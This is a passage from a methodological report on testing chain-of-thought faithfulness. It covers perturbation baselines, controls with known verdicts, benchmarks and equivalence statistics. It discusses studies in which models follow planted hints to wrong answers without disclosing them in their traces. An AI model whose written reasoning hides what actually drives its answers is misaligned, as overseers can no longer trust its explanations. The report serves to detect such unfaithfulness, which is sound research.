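If the model always solves the pens problem, all its traces end in 150 and make that answer almost certain. The original trace is then no more likely to rank first than any resampled trace, even if the model copies its answer from the trace and couldn't solve the problem without one. The test has no power here because it compares the original only with other traces that the model writes.

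Macar and colleagues' method has the same difficulty, since they say it "hinges on variability". For the interview experiment, they chose prompts on which the model's decisions were mixed, with 46% in favour of an interview on average. If a model always answers a question the same way, a researcher has to remove or alter the trace to learn whether the answer depends on it, and the altered text may be off-policy.

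### What selection brings along

Choosing samples that express one meaning also selects whatever else tends to come with that meaning. Suppose a researcher resamples the trace about the pens, looking for sentences that express doubt, and finds "But is the rent per day or per week?" If the model then answers 174, the doubt itself may have had no effect, since the sentence also suggested that the rent might be due only once. To separate the two, the researcher could compare several doubts with different content, and insert a resampled sentence from the same position that expresses no doubt.

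A model is also more likely to write a doubtful sentence when it is already close to changing its answer, and at such a point many sentences might change it. A fair comparison therefore puts the off-policy sentences at the same points as the doubtful ones.

Another experiment in *Thought Branches* shows how selecting traces can affect a whole curve. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, followed by the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on. The share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer rose gradually as sentences were added, which they interpret as many small nudges from the hint.

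Any trace that ends in a particular wrong answer should make that answer more likely as the model reads more of it. The appropriate null baseline is therefore a set of traces that were written without a hint but happened to end in the same wrong answers. If the probability of the wrong answer rose in the same way across these traces, the gradual rise in the hinted traces would be little evidence about the hint.

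### The cost of resampling

Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is the amount of computation it requires. Sampling 100 continuations for each sentence of a 100-sentence trace produces 10,000 continuations. They average about half the length of the trace, so together they are as long as about 5,000 full traces.

The whole-trace randomization test takes much less compute. With 200 questions and 19 fresh traces for each, it requires generating 3,800 traces and doing a short calculation for each one. Testing every sentence separately would again take a lot of compute, as *Panning for Gold* warns for tests of many variables. To keep the overall false-rejection rate at 5% across 100 sentences, a simple correction requires p-values of 0.0005 or less, which takes at least 1,999 fresh draws per sentence.

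Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete one sentence at a time from a fixed trace and measure how the log-probability of each later sentence changes. This takes less compute than resampling because the model generates no new text and only has to read the trace about once per sentence. However, each deletion leaves a gap that the model did not write, and the method measures effects within one trace instead of across the traces the model might have written.

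## Testing the tests on cases where the right verdict is known

A faithfulness test can indicate dependence that isn't there or miss dependence that is. Researchers can measure both errors by running the test on cases where they already know the right verdict. These include positive controls, where the trace must drive the answer, and negative controls, where it cannot. A good test separates the two, and its false-positive rate on negative controls is no higher than the stated rate.

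### Controls with a known cause

The simplest negative control is a small program that receives a question and a trace but passes only the question to the model. The answers then can't depend on the trace, so an exact test at the 5% level should report dependence in about 5% of runs. In 400 runs, that is about 20 false positives, and chance would rarely produce fewer than 12 or more than 28. Computing the p-value as b/B with 20 rearrangements, the mistake that raises the error rate to 9.5%, would produce about 38. Each run needs a separate set of questions, because traces for the same question aren't independent evidence.

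This control is too easy for a test of semantic dependence, because it also removes surface dependence. A stricter program replaces each trace with a string of dots of the same length before the model reads it, so the answers can depend on the trace's length but not on its meaning. A researcher who compares traces with no trace may find a large effect and wrongly attribute it to meaning. Comparing traces with filler of equal length should show no effect. For other baselines, the program should pass on only the kept properties s(z), which makes the null hypothesis true by construction. Schreiber and Schmitz used the same strategy to expose the flaw in amplitude-adjusted surrogates.

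For a positive control, the researcher can move a necessary fact from the question into the trace. Suppose the question about the pens no longer gives the rent, and the trace stops after "36 - 6 = 30". If the researcher changes the rent in the trace to 8 or 10 dollars and updates the result of the subtraction, the answer should change from 150 to 140 or 130. A model that gives all three answers must have used the trace, and it can't have copied the total, because the trace doesn't contain it. A test that finds no dependence in this case lacks power.

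To find out how weak a dependence the test can detect, the program could pass on the real trace for only 20% of the questions and drop it for the rest.

These proposed controls mainly check the statistics and the choice of surrogate. They can't reproduce the behavior of a model that detects an edit and corrects it. Published benchmarks are designed to stay closer to ordinary explanations, but their labels are less certain.

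### Explanations that fit an edited belief

One way to get explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful is to edit the facts a model has learned. For example, the correct answer to how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits is 2. If researchers edit the model so that it classifies a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture, the answer is still 2. An explanation from the edited model is faithful if it counts the countertop and the kiwifruit, and unfaithful if it counts the grape and the kiwifruit.

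A faithfulness metric F should give the faithful explanation f a higher score than the unfaithful explanation u. Diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does. With ties counted as half,

D = (1/n) Σ ( 1[F(fᵢ) > F(uᵢ)] + ½ · 1[F(fᵢ) = F(uᵢ)] ).

A metric that carries no information scores 0.5. The tests of 2023 have been through this check on fact-checking, analogies, object counting and questions that need several facts, with a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters and a Gemma model of 9 billion. The averages cover all eight combinations of model and task:

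| Test | Average diagnosticity | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.73 | 0.56, 0.89 |
| Early answering | 0.65 | 0.44, 0.86 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.54 | 0.40, 0.64 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.48 | 0.39, 0.56 |

Only the filler test scored significantly above 0.5 for both models on every task. These scores come from continuous versions of the tests, which use the model's probabilities. When the tests recorded only whether the answer changed, the filler test's score for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.83 to 0.50. This drop is unsurprising because both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so most pairs probably tied.

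The success of filler is weaker evidence for filler as a null baseline than it looks. Suppose the metric is the drop in the answer's probability,

F(z) = P(a | q, z) − P(a | q, filler).

If the same three dots replace both explanations, the filler term is identical for f and u and cancels when the two scores are compared. Any fixed replacement, including an empty trace, would therefore have the same diagnosticity. A high diagnosticity score shows that the model is more confident after an explanation that fits its edited belief, but it doesn't show that dots are the right comparison. The original version replaced every character with three dots, so the filler's length differed between explanations. Using three dots in total raised the scores on three tasks and left them about the same on object counting.

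The labels also depend on whether the edit worked. The researchers checked this by comparing how well the edited model predicted the two explanations. It predicted the one labeled faithful better in nearly all fact-checking cases but in less than half of the analogy cases, perhaps because the analogy edits contradicted well-known facts such as capital cities. A metric that scores below 0.5 on analogies may therefore be judging the model correctly and losing points only because the labels are wrong.

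Edited models may not resemble natural ones either. The main experiments edited models by stating the new facts in the prompt, so the faithful explanation may have had an advantage from sharing words with the prompt. Changing the model's parameters gave similar results except on fact-checking, where those edits worked much less well, so shared wording probably doesn't fully account for the results. But most of the experiments used synthetic explanations. When Qwen wrote its own explanations for analogies and object counting, they often failed to reflect the edits, so nobody could be sure they were faithful.

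The labels also don't directly address what most perturbation tests are about, which is whether the model's answer depends on the explanation. An explanation can fit the model's beliefs perfectly even if the model would give the same answer without reading it. Diagnosticity therefore comes closer to checking whether a test detects accurate reports of the model's beliefs than whether it detects dependence.

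### Labels from people who read the trace

People can also label traces that models write in the ordinary way. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, collected more than 1,000 traces from four models on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts read the question, the trace and the answer, and marked each trace as faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. They worked independently, then discussed disagreements and low-confidence cases, and finally checked each other's labels and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. Their agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject, but it was measured after discussion, so it doesn't show how often two new readers would agree.

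The experts looked for two kinds of unfaithfulness: reasoning built to justify an answer already chosen, and reasoning whose steps don't connect properly. The most common sign was a skipped step (24% of cases), followed by an explanation that favoured the chosen option and neglected the others (20%).

Neither sign shows what caused the answer. If the trace about the pens went straight from "12 x 3 = 36" to "The answer is 150", a reader would notice the missing steps, but the model's answer might still depend on the 36. A complete and orderly trace could also have no effect on the answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal reasoning path is "unobservable" and treat the visible signs as a practical substitute.

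Mistakes may also affect readers' judgments of faithfulness. The instructions told readers to ignore whether the answer was correct, but they labelled 52% of the traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. The reasoning behind wrong answers may actually be less faithful, or errors may make a trace look disconnected from its answer.

The benchmark compares eleven detection methods with these labels. Here are the kappas for four of them on the logic questions, in hundredths, so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give:

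| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | −15.3 | −5.5 | −2.5 | 2.1 |
| Early answering | −10.7 | −14.6 | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| Adding mistakes | 12.3 | 21.6 | 29.6 | 6.1 |
| Language model judging the whole trace | 45.6 | 46.5 | 58.8 | 30.0 |

With at most 100 traces per model, a kappa has a standard error of up to about 10 hundredths, so we can't distinguish early answering from guessing, while adding mistakes agrees slightly with the labels. On algebra, adding mistakes reached 54.0 for Llama but only 10.7 for Qwen. Shen and colleagues suggest that an edit is informative only if it changes a step that matters, which is more likely in mathematics.

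Their main comparison uses a different score, F1, which combines the share of unfaithful traces that a method flags with the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful. A useless method can have a respectable F1. About a third of the traces are labelled "unfaithful", so a method that flagged every trace would score about 50. Early answering had an F1 of 48.6 for Llama on the logic questions, but a negative kappa.

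The low kappas don't show that perturbation tests in general are unreliable, because the benchmark treats an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness, with no null baseline and no allowance for questions the model could answer without a trace. It would also count redundant steps and silent corrections as unfaithful. Even a perfect test of whether the answer depends on the trace might disagree with labels based on how the trace reads.

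The judge's prompt contains the same two definitions of unfaithfulness that the experts used, which explains its better results more simply than insight into the model would. The judge has no access to the model's internal states, and its agreement with the experts shows that a language model can apply their definitions fairly well.

### Two models in the wrong order

A disagreement between a metric and its labels can also be hard to interpret when the labels come from language models. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compares Qwen3-8B with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on science questions where a planted hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that 89.4% of Qwen's traces did, compared with 54.3% of DeepSeek's, so the paper treats Qwen as the more faithful model.

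One of the metrics under test hides the trace with an attention mask and measures how far the distribution of answers moves:

KL-Nec = D_KL[ p(a | q, z) ‖ p(a | q) ].

A larger value should mean that the trace is more necessary. The two models differed significantly, but Qwen had the smaller value when it should have had the larger one. A gradient-based metric put them in the expected order. It estimates how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token's representation, then computes the trace's share of that sensitivity.

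The paper's explanation concerns answers with low entropy, meaning the model is almost certain of them. Its direct evidence is for a companion metric that hides the question instead of the trace. On a model trained to repair code, that metric depended strongly on the answers' entropy but didn't consistently rise or fall as entropy increased. The paper infers only that KL-Nec "carries a bias".

Near-certainty can distort a divergence. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 1 with the trace and 0.001 without it. The divergence is −log 0.001, or about 6.9. If the probability without the trace is 0.000001 instead, the divergence doubles to about 13.8, although in both cases hiding the trace makes a certain answer practically impossible.

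Alternatively, KL-Nec may have been right about dependence. The hint is in the question, so the model can still see it when the trace is masked. If the trace reads "The hint says C, so I will answer C", it discloses the cause, yet the model could give the same answer without the trace. A long argument for C with no mention of the hint might have more influence. The judges measured disclosure and KL-Nec measures necessity, so they could rank two models differently and both be correct.

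Disclosure is also a debatable standard for faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't include everything that influenced the answer. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other faithfulness metrics.

The validation would be weak even with a perfect standard, because it compares only two models. A metric unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The small p-values show that the two models' scores differ, but the models differ in many ways besides faithfulness. Ranking ten or twenty models would be a much better check.

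### Verdicts that should stay the same

A metric may also match the labels under some conditions and fail under others. *SIFT* tests this with pairs of traces that should get the same verdict, such as a trace and its paraphrase. It covers six detectors (programs that classify traces as faithful or unfaithful) and 14,996 traces built from 750 questions. Some of the labels rely on planted cues.

The detector most similar to the perturbation tests was trained to classify traces by how a model's answers change in response to edits. On familiar data, it scored a faithful trace higher than an unfaithful one 85% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. This fell to 64% on traces from other models, 61% on other subjects and 57% in another language. Its verdict changed after 33% of paraphrases and 37% of changes to the hint's format, but only 7% of changes to the order of the steps.

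Some of those changes would have happened anyway. When the researchers retrained the same detector with a different random seed, 8 of every 100 verdicts changed, compared with an average of 28 across all the altered conditions. The paper's claim that random seeds cause over 80% of the instability holds for only one of the six detectors. For the other five, the share is between 27% and 30%, so the altered conditions mattered more than the seed. This report earlier connected the claim with sampling several traces, but the seeds controlled how the detectors were trained, not how the models wrote their traces.

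Some of the changed verdicts may have been correct. The auditors checked that each alteration preserved the label, but they acknowledge that they didn't check whether it preserved the computation behind the answer. For example, a model may depend on a trace in English but ignore the same trace in Turkish.

*SIFT* also proves that if two mechanisms respond identically to every edit in a test, no analysis of those responses can tell them apart. For example, one model might ignore the trace about the pens, while another reads it but corrects any line that conflicts with the question. Both would answer 150 after every false step, so trying more false steps wouldn't help. Deleting the rent from the question but leaving it in the trace would distinguish them, because only the model that reads the trace could still work out the profit.

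## Matching the baseline to the claim

A comparison with a baseline can show only that something the baseline destroys matters to the answer. The table lists what each baseline destroys and a mistaken conclusion that people often draw from the comparison.

| Baseline | Keeps | Destroys | Still confounded | Claim it can support | Common wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | The question | The whole trace | Content, length, format, change in style of reply | The answer depends on having some trace | The reasoning is what helps |
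| Filler of equal length | Token count | Words, format, answer line | Meaning, vocabulary, disruption by odd text | Something besides length matters | Meaning drives the answer |
| Donor trace | Fluency, format, matched length | Link to the question | Steps, answer line, harm done by the donor | It matters which trace the model reads | The model follows the steps |
| Word shuffle | Word counts | Word order | Syntax, position of the answer | Word order matters | A small drop means that meaning is irrelevant |
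| Sentence shuffle | Each sentence | Sentence order | Order of steps, position of the answer line | Sentence order matters | A small drop means that the trace is unused |
| Answer line removed | The steps | The stated answer | Results left in the last step, disruption by the gap | The stated answer adds something to the steps | A large drop means that the steps are unused |
| Corrupted steps | Length, format, most wording | The truth of some values | False content, unlikely tokens, repair by the model | With a paraphrase as control, the values matter | No change means that the steps are unused |
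| Resampled trace | The question, on-policy text | What this particular trace says | Everything that varies between traces, including the stated answer | It matters which trace the model happened to write | No difference means that the trace is unnecessary |

### Two ways to be wrong

One error is to claim that a trace's meaning drives the answer when surface features are enough to explain the result. For example, accuracy may drop with donor traces only because the model copies the last line, so the drop doesn't prove that the model follows the calculation. The opposite error is to claim that the model didn't use its trace when the test had too little power to detect that use.

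These errors resemble the false positives and false negatives of ordinary statistics, but a researcher can wrongly credit the meaning of a trace even when the statistics are flawless. If a model copies, donor traces really do work less well than the original. The mistake is to infer from this that meaning is responsible, so a larger sample only makes the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion.

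A larger sample reduces the risk of wrongly dismissing a trace, as long as the measure has room to change. When Li and colleagues replaced steps written after the answer had settled, they also recorded the answer's probability. It was already close to 1 in most of those traces, so this measure was less sensitive than it looked.

They also cut traces short. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut at a settled step than at a random one. They interpret this as evidence that the settled steps are unnecessary. But settled steps probably come later in a trace on average, so cutting there would leave the model more to read, which could explain the higher accuracy. A control cut at a similar position would test this.

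### One data set, three conclusions

Suppose a model writes traces for 400 word problems like the one about the pens. A researcher stores the traces, alters them and makes the model answer immediately. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| What the model reads after the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No trace | 30% |
| Filler of equal length | 34% |
| Donor trace of equal length | 12% |
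| Words shuffled | 61% |
| Sentences shuffled, answer line still last | 87% |
| Steps corrupted, answer line kept | 88% |
| Answer line removed | 82% |
| Answer line removed, steps paraphrased | 80% |
| Answer line removed, steps corrupted | 35% |
| Intact trace | 90% |

The researcher corrupts the steps by making the first result false and carrying the error through the later ones. The results in the pens trace become 37, 31 and 155, while the answer line, if there is one, stays at 150.

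Accuracy falls by 78 points with donor traces, and a researcher who used only this baseline would probably conclude that the model follows the reasoning in its trace. Corrupting the steps but keeping the answer line lowers accuracy by only 2 points, which suggests that the trace does not drive the answer. Filler lowers accuracy by 56 points, which suggests that something in the trace besides its length affects the answer.

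Only the conclusion from filler is consistent with the rest of the table. The model does worse with a donor trace than with no trace, as it would if it simply copied the donor's answer line. The theory that the trace is decoration can't explain why the model loses 60 points without one. The filler conclusion holds up because it is so broad. The "something" in the trace that matters could be the vocabulary, the answer line or the calculation.

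The rows without an answer line support a stronger claim. Paraphrasing the steps lowers the score by 2 points there, and corrupting them lowers it by 47. If 220 of the 400 answers after corrupted steps also match the false total, such as 155 for the pens, then the model depends on values in the steps, at least when there is no answer line to copy.

The model may still be using only the last equation, which contains the total. To find out, the researcher would have to cut off each trace just before that total, at "31 x 5 =", and check whether the model still answers 155.

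### Claiming that a trace has no effect

In the example, corrupting the steps while keeping the answer line lowered accuracy by 2 points. Suppose 20 answers went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. A sign test then gives p = 0.22, which is not evidence that the effect is zero. Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect is common well beyond research on language models. Lakens (2017) reports in *Equivalence Tests* that 108 articles in one psychology journal used the words "no effect", and that almost all of them based this on a non-significant result.

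No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can show that the effect is smaller than a margin Δ chosen before looking at the data. The usual method is two one-sided tests. Let d be the average difference between two conditions over n questions, and s the standard deviation of the differences. The test statistics are

t_L = (d + Δ) / (s/√n) and t_U = (d − Δ) / (s/√n).

In a large sample, the researcher can claim equivalence at the 5% level if t_L is at least 1.645 and t_U is at most −1.645. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −Δ and +Δ.

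When answers are scored right or wrong, each difference is 1, 0 or −1, so s² = ψ − d², where ψ is the share of questions on which exactly one condition is right. In the example, ψ is 32/400 = 0.08 and the standard error is about 1.4 points. The test fails with a margin of 3 points (t_L = 0.71) but succeeds with a margin of 5 points (t_L = 2.13, t_U = −4.96). A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the data could therefore get either result.

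If the true difference is zero, the number of questions needed is roughly

n = (z_α + z_β/2)² s² / Δ²,

where β is the accepted chance of failing to establish equivalence. For a 5% error rate and 80% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 1.282. With s² = 0.08 and a margin of 3 points, n is 762.

The researcher may not know ψ in advance. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives a range for ψ when two medical tests are used on the same patients, and the same formula works when a model answers the same questions under two conditions. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂, ψ lies between |p₁ − p₂| and p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂. For two accuracies of 90%, the upper limit is 0.18, which raises n to 1,713. The required n also rises if corrupting the steps really lowers accuracy by 2 points, because only 1 point then separates the true effect from the margin. In that case,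 the test needs about 4,900 questions.

When neither theory nor practice suggests a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably detect. That keeps the test feasible, but "no effect" then means something different at each sample size. For traces, a margin set as a fraction of the whole trace's effect seems easier to interpret. In the example, the trace adds 60 points, so a margin of 3 points is one twentieth of its effect.

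The choice of margin would have decided the result for Li and colleagues' settled steps, which would pass at 2 points and fail at 1. Replacing an ordinary step lowered the score by about 2 points, so with the larger margin, an effect nearly as large as an ordinary step's would count as no effect.

An effect can also be detectable but negligible. When Wang and Wei deleted explicit statements of the answer, the score on LogiQA fell by a statistically significant amount, but only by about half a percentage point. This small drop is stronger evidence that those statements mattered little than the non-significant results on their other two benchmarks are.

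Researchers can use the margin for positive claims too. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes the minimum-effect test, which checks whether an effect is larger than the margin rather than zero. This suits language models, where the exact null hypothesis is almost always false, but it needs more data than a test against zero.

An edit can affect a model's answers even if accuracy stays the same. In the example, 32 answers changed between right and wrong, but most of the gains and losses cancelled out. If identical reruns changed only 3% of answers that way, the 8% after corruption would suggest an effect. Anyone claiming that the model ignores its steps should therefore set the margin on how far the flip rate exceeds the noise floor.

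### Beating every relevant baseline

A baseline suits a claim if it removes the property the claim is about and keeps the features that could otherwise explain the result. For a claim about meaning, filler is suitable because it keeps the trace's length, and a donor trace is suitable because it keeps fluency and format. A sentence shuffle is unsuitable because it preserves most of the meaning. A model that relied entirely on meaning might do just as well with shuffled sentences, so a researcher who required the real trace to beat the shuffle could dismiss a trace that the model uses.

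A claim of semantic dependence should hold against all the relevant baselines, because any baseline that matches the real trace's accuracy offers another explanation for the result. Beating only the weakest one is too easy. The donors in the example score 12%, and some kinds of filler reduce accuracy to zero by making the model abandon the answer format.

The matching procedure is an intersection-union test. The researcher tests the real trace against each baseline at the 5% level and makes the claim only if every test is significant. The p-value for the whole claim is the largest of the separate p-values.

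Requiring the real trace to beat every baseline needs no correction for multiple testing. If the claim is false, the real trace doesn't beat at least one baseline, and the test against that baseline succeeds by chance at most 5% of the time. The claim requires every test to succeed, so the chance of wrongly accepting it is also at most 5%. The two one-sided tests for equivalence can each use the full 5% for the same reason.

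Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005) point out in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic* that the comparisons don't have to be independent. Their result covers pairs such as A − C and B − C, which share condition C. Tests on traces always have this form because they compare every baseline with the same real traces.

Widely used brain-imaging software tested whether several effects were all absent, and researchers very often mistakenly took a significant result to mean that all the effects were present. With three independent comparisons, a test of that kind can reject its null hypothesis at the 5% level when all three p-values are below 0.37, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. If a trace easily beats two baselines but is no better than the third, a researcher who misreads the test in this way would wrongly claim that it beats all three about 37% of the time.

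The error rate also rises if beating any one baseline is enough. For three independent tests at the 5% level, Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, gives the chance of at least one false positive as

1 − (1 − 0.05)³ = 0.143.

If a researcher tests against three baselines and claims that at least one comparison shows an effect, testing each at about 1.7% keeps the overall false-positive rate to 5%. Rubin argues that a researcher who makes a separate claim about each baseline needs no correction, because each claim has only one chance to be wrong. That seems right if the researcher reports every comparison. A researcher who runs three and reports only the one that worked is making an "at least one" claim, even if the paper presents it as a claim about a single baseline.

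Requiring the real trace to beat every baseline reduces statistical power. If each of three independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, all three succeed only 51% of the time. Each would need about a 93% chance for all three to succeed 80% of the time. The loss is usually smaller for traces because the comparisons share the real-trace scores and so aren't independent. The same trade-off arises in drug trials. A trial that must succeed on two outcomes needs no correction for multiple testing but may be more likely to miss a benefit, according to *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*, a summary of US guidance by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

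Garcia in effect applies this rule to corrupted traces. He accepts a claim about which part of a trace matters only if the trace clearly raises accuracy. On his 60 artificial problems, corrupting the first third of the trace lowered the smallest Qwen model's accuracy by 16.7 points (p = 0.006), but the trace had raised it by only 10 points over the question alone (p = 0.18). The p-value for the combined claim is therefore 0.18, the larger of the two, and he treats that model's result as descriptive.

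Claims that cover several models or benchmarks need to be checked against the baselines on each one. Chen and colleagues say that shuffled traces carry "genuine extractable signal" because they beat both an absent trace and random tokens. Word-shuffled traces did beat both on AIME, but on CodeElo, OLMo did worse with word-shuffled traces than with no trace.

### Why the differences do not add up

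The successive gains in Wang and Wei's main experiment, from no trace up to the intact one, sum to the full effect because each difference starts where the previous one ended. This would be true of any such series, so the sum alone doesn't show that the baselines break down the trace's effect.

But each gain measures what a property adds to those restored before it. Order can appear to add almost nothing when it is restored last, yet in Chen and colleagues' tests it had a large effect on GPT-OSS once the question and the prose had been removed.

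Four numbers from the invented data show the problem:

| | Answer line kept | Answer line removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 90% | 82% |
| Corrupted steps | 88% | 35% |

Removing the answer line from the intact trace lowers the score by 8 points, corrupting the steps lowers it by 2, and doing both lowers it by 55. When both changes have been made, restoring only the answer line raises the score by 53 points, and restoring only the steps raises it by 47. The two parts therefore seem to account for 10 points of the 55-point effect when each is changed separately, and 100 points when each is restored separately.

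The difference is an interaction, which researchers can calculate directly:

90 − 88 − 82 + 35 = −45.

If the two losses added up, accuracy after both changes would be 80%, but it is 45 points lower. The negative interaction means the answer line and the steps can replace each other. The ceiling of 100% doesn't explain the interaction, since adding the losses on a log-odds scale still predicts about 79%. Garcia's own 2 × 2 experiment has the same kind of interaction.

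Averaging over the two orders gives 24.5 points for the steps and 30.5 for the answer line, which sum to 55. This average, called the Shapley value, can be a convenient summary, but it hides the main finding that either the steps or the answer line alone is usually enough for the model.

Comparisons between other baselines can be even less meaningful, because the baselines aren't nested. A donor keeps everything that filler of the same length keeps, plus fluent text and a familiar layout, yet it scores 22 points lower in the example. The donor also contains a wrong answer, which filler doesn't, and this is a more likely cause of the lower score than fluency and layout. It would therefore be misleading to say that fluency and layout contribute minus 22 points.

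To find out how two properties work together, the researcher has to remove each one alone and then both, as in the 2 × 2 table. With more than a few properties, there are too many combinations to test them all, so it makes sense to start with the answer line, which is often the largest confound.

### What to report

A reader can judge a faithfulness test properly only if the paper states:

1. The claim, worded so that a result could contradict it, such as "changing a calculated value changes the answer".
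2. The kept properties s(z) of each surrogate, with examples of the altered text.
3. The readout mode. This includes whether the model read a finished trace or continued an edited one, whether it could write more before answering, and whether the researcher wrote the start of its reply.
4. The treatment of the answer line, the exact wording of any placeholder, and whether the final result still appears elsewhere in the trace.
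5. The noise floor in every condition, from reruns that repeat all the random steps.
6. The unit of resampling, which is normally the question, and the number of units as well as the number of traces.
7. The margin, the reason for it, and whether the researcher fixed it before seeing the results.
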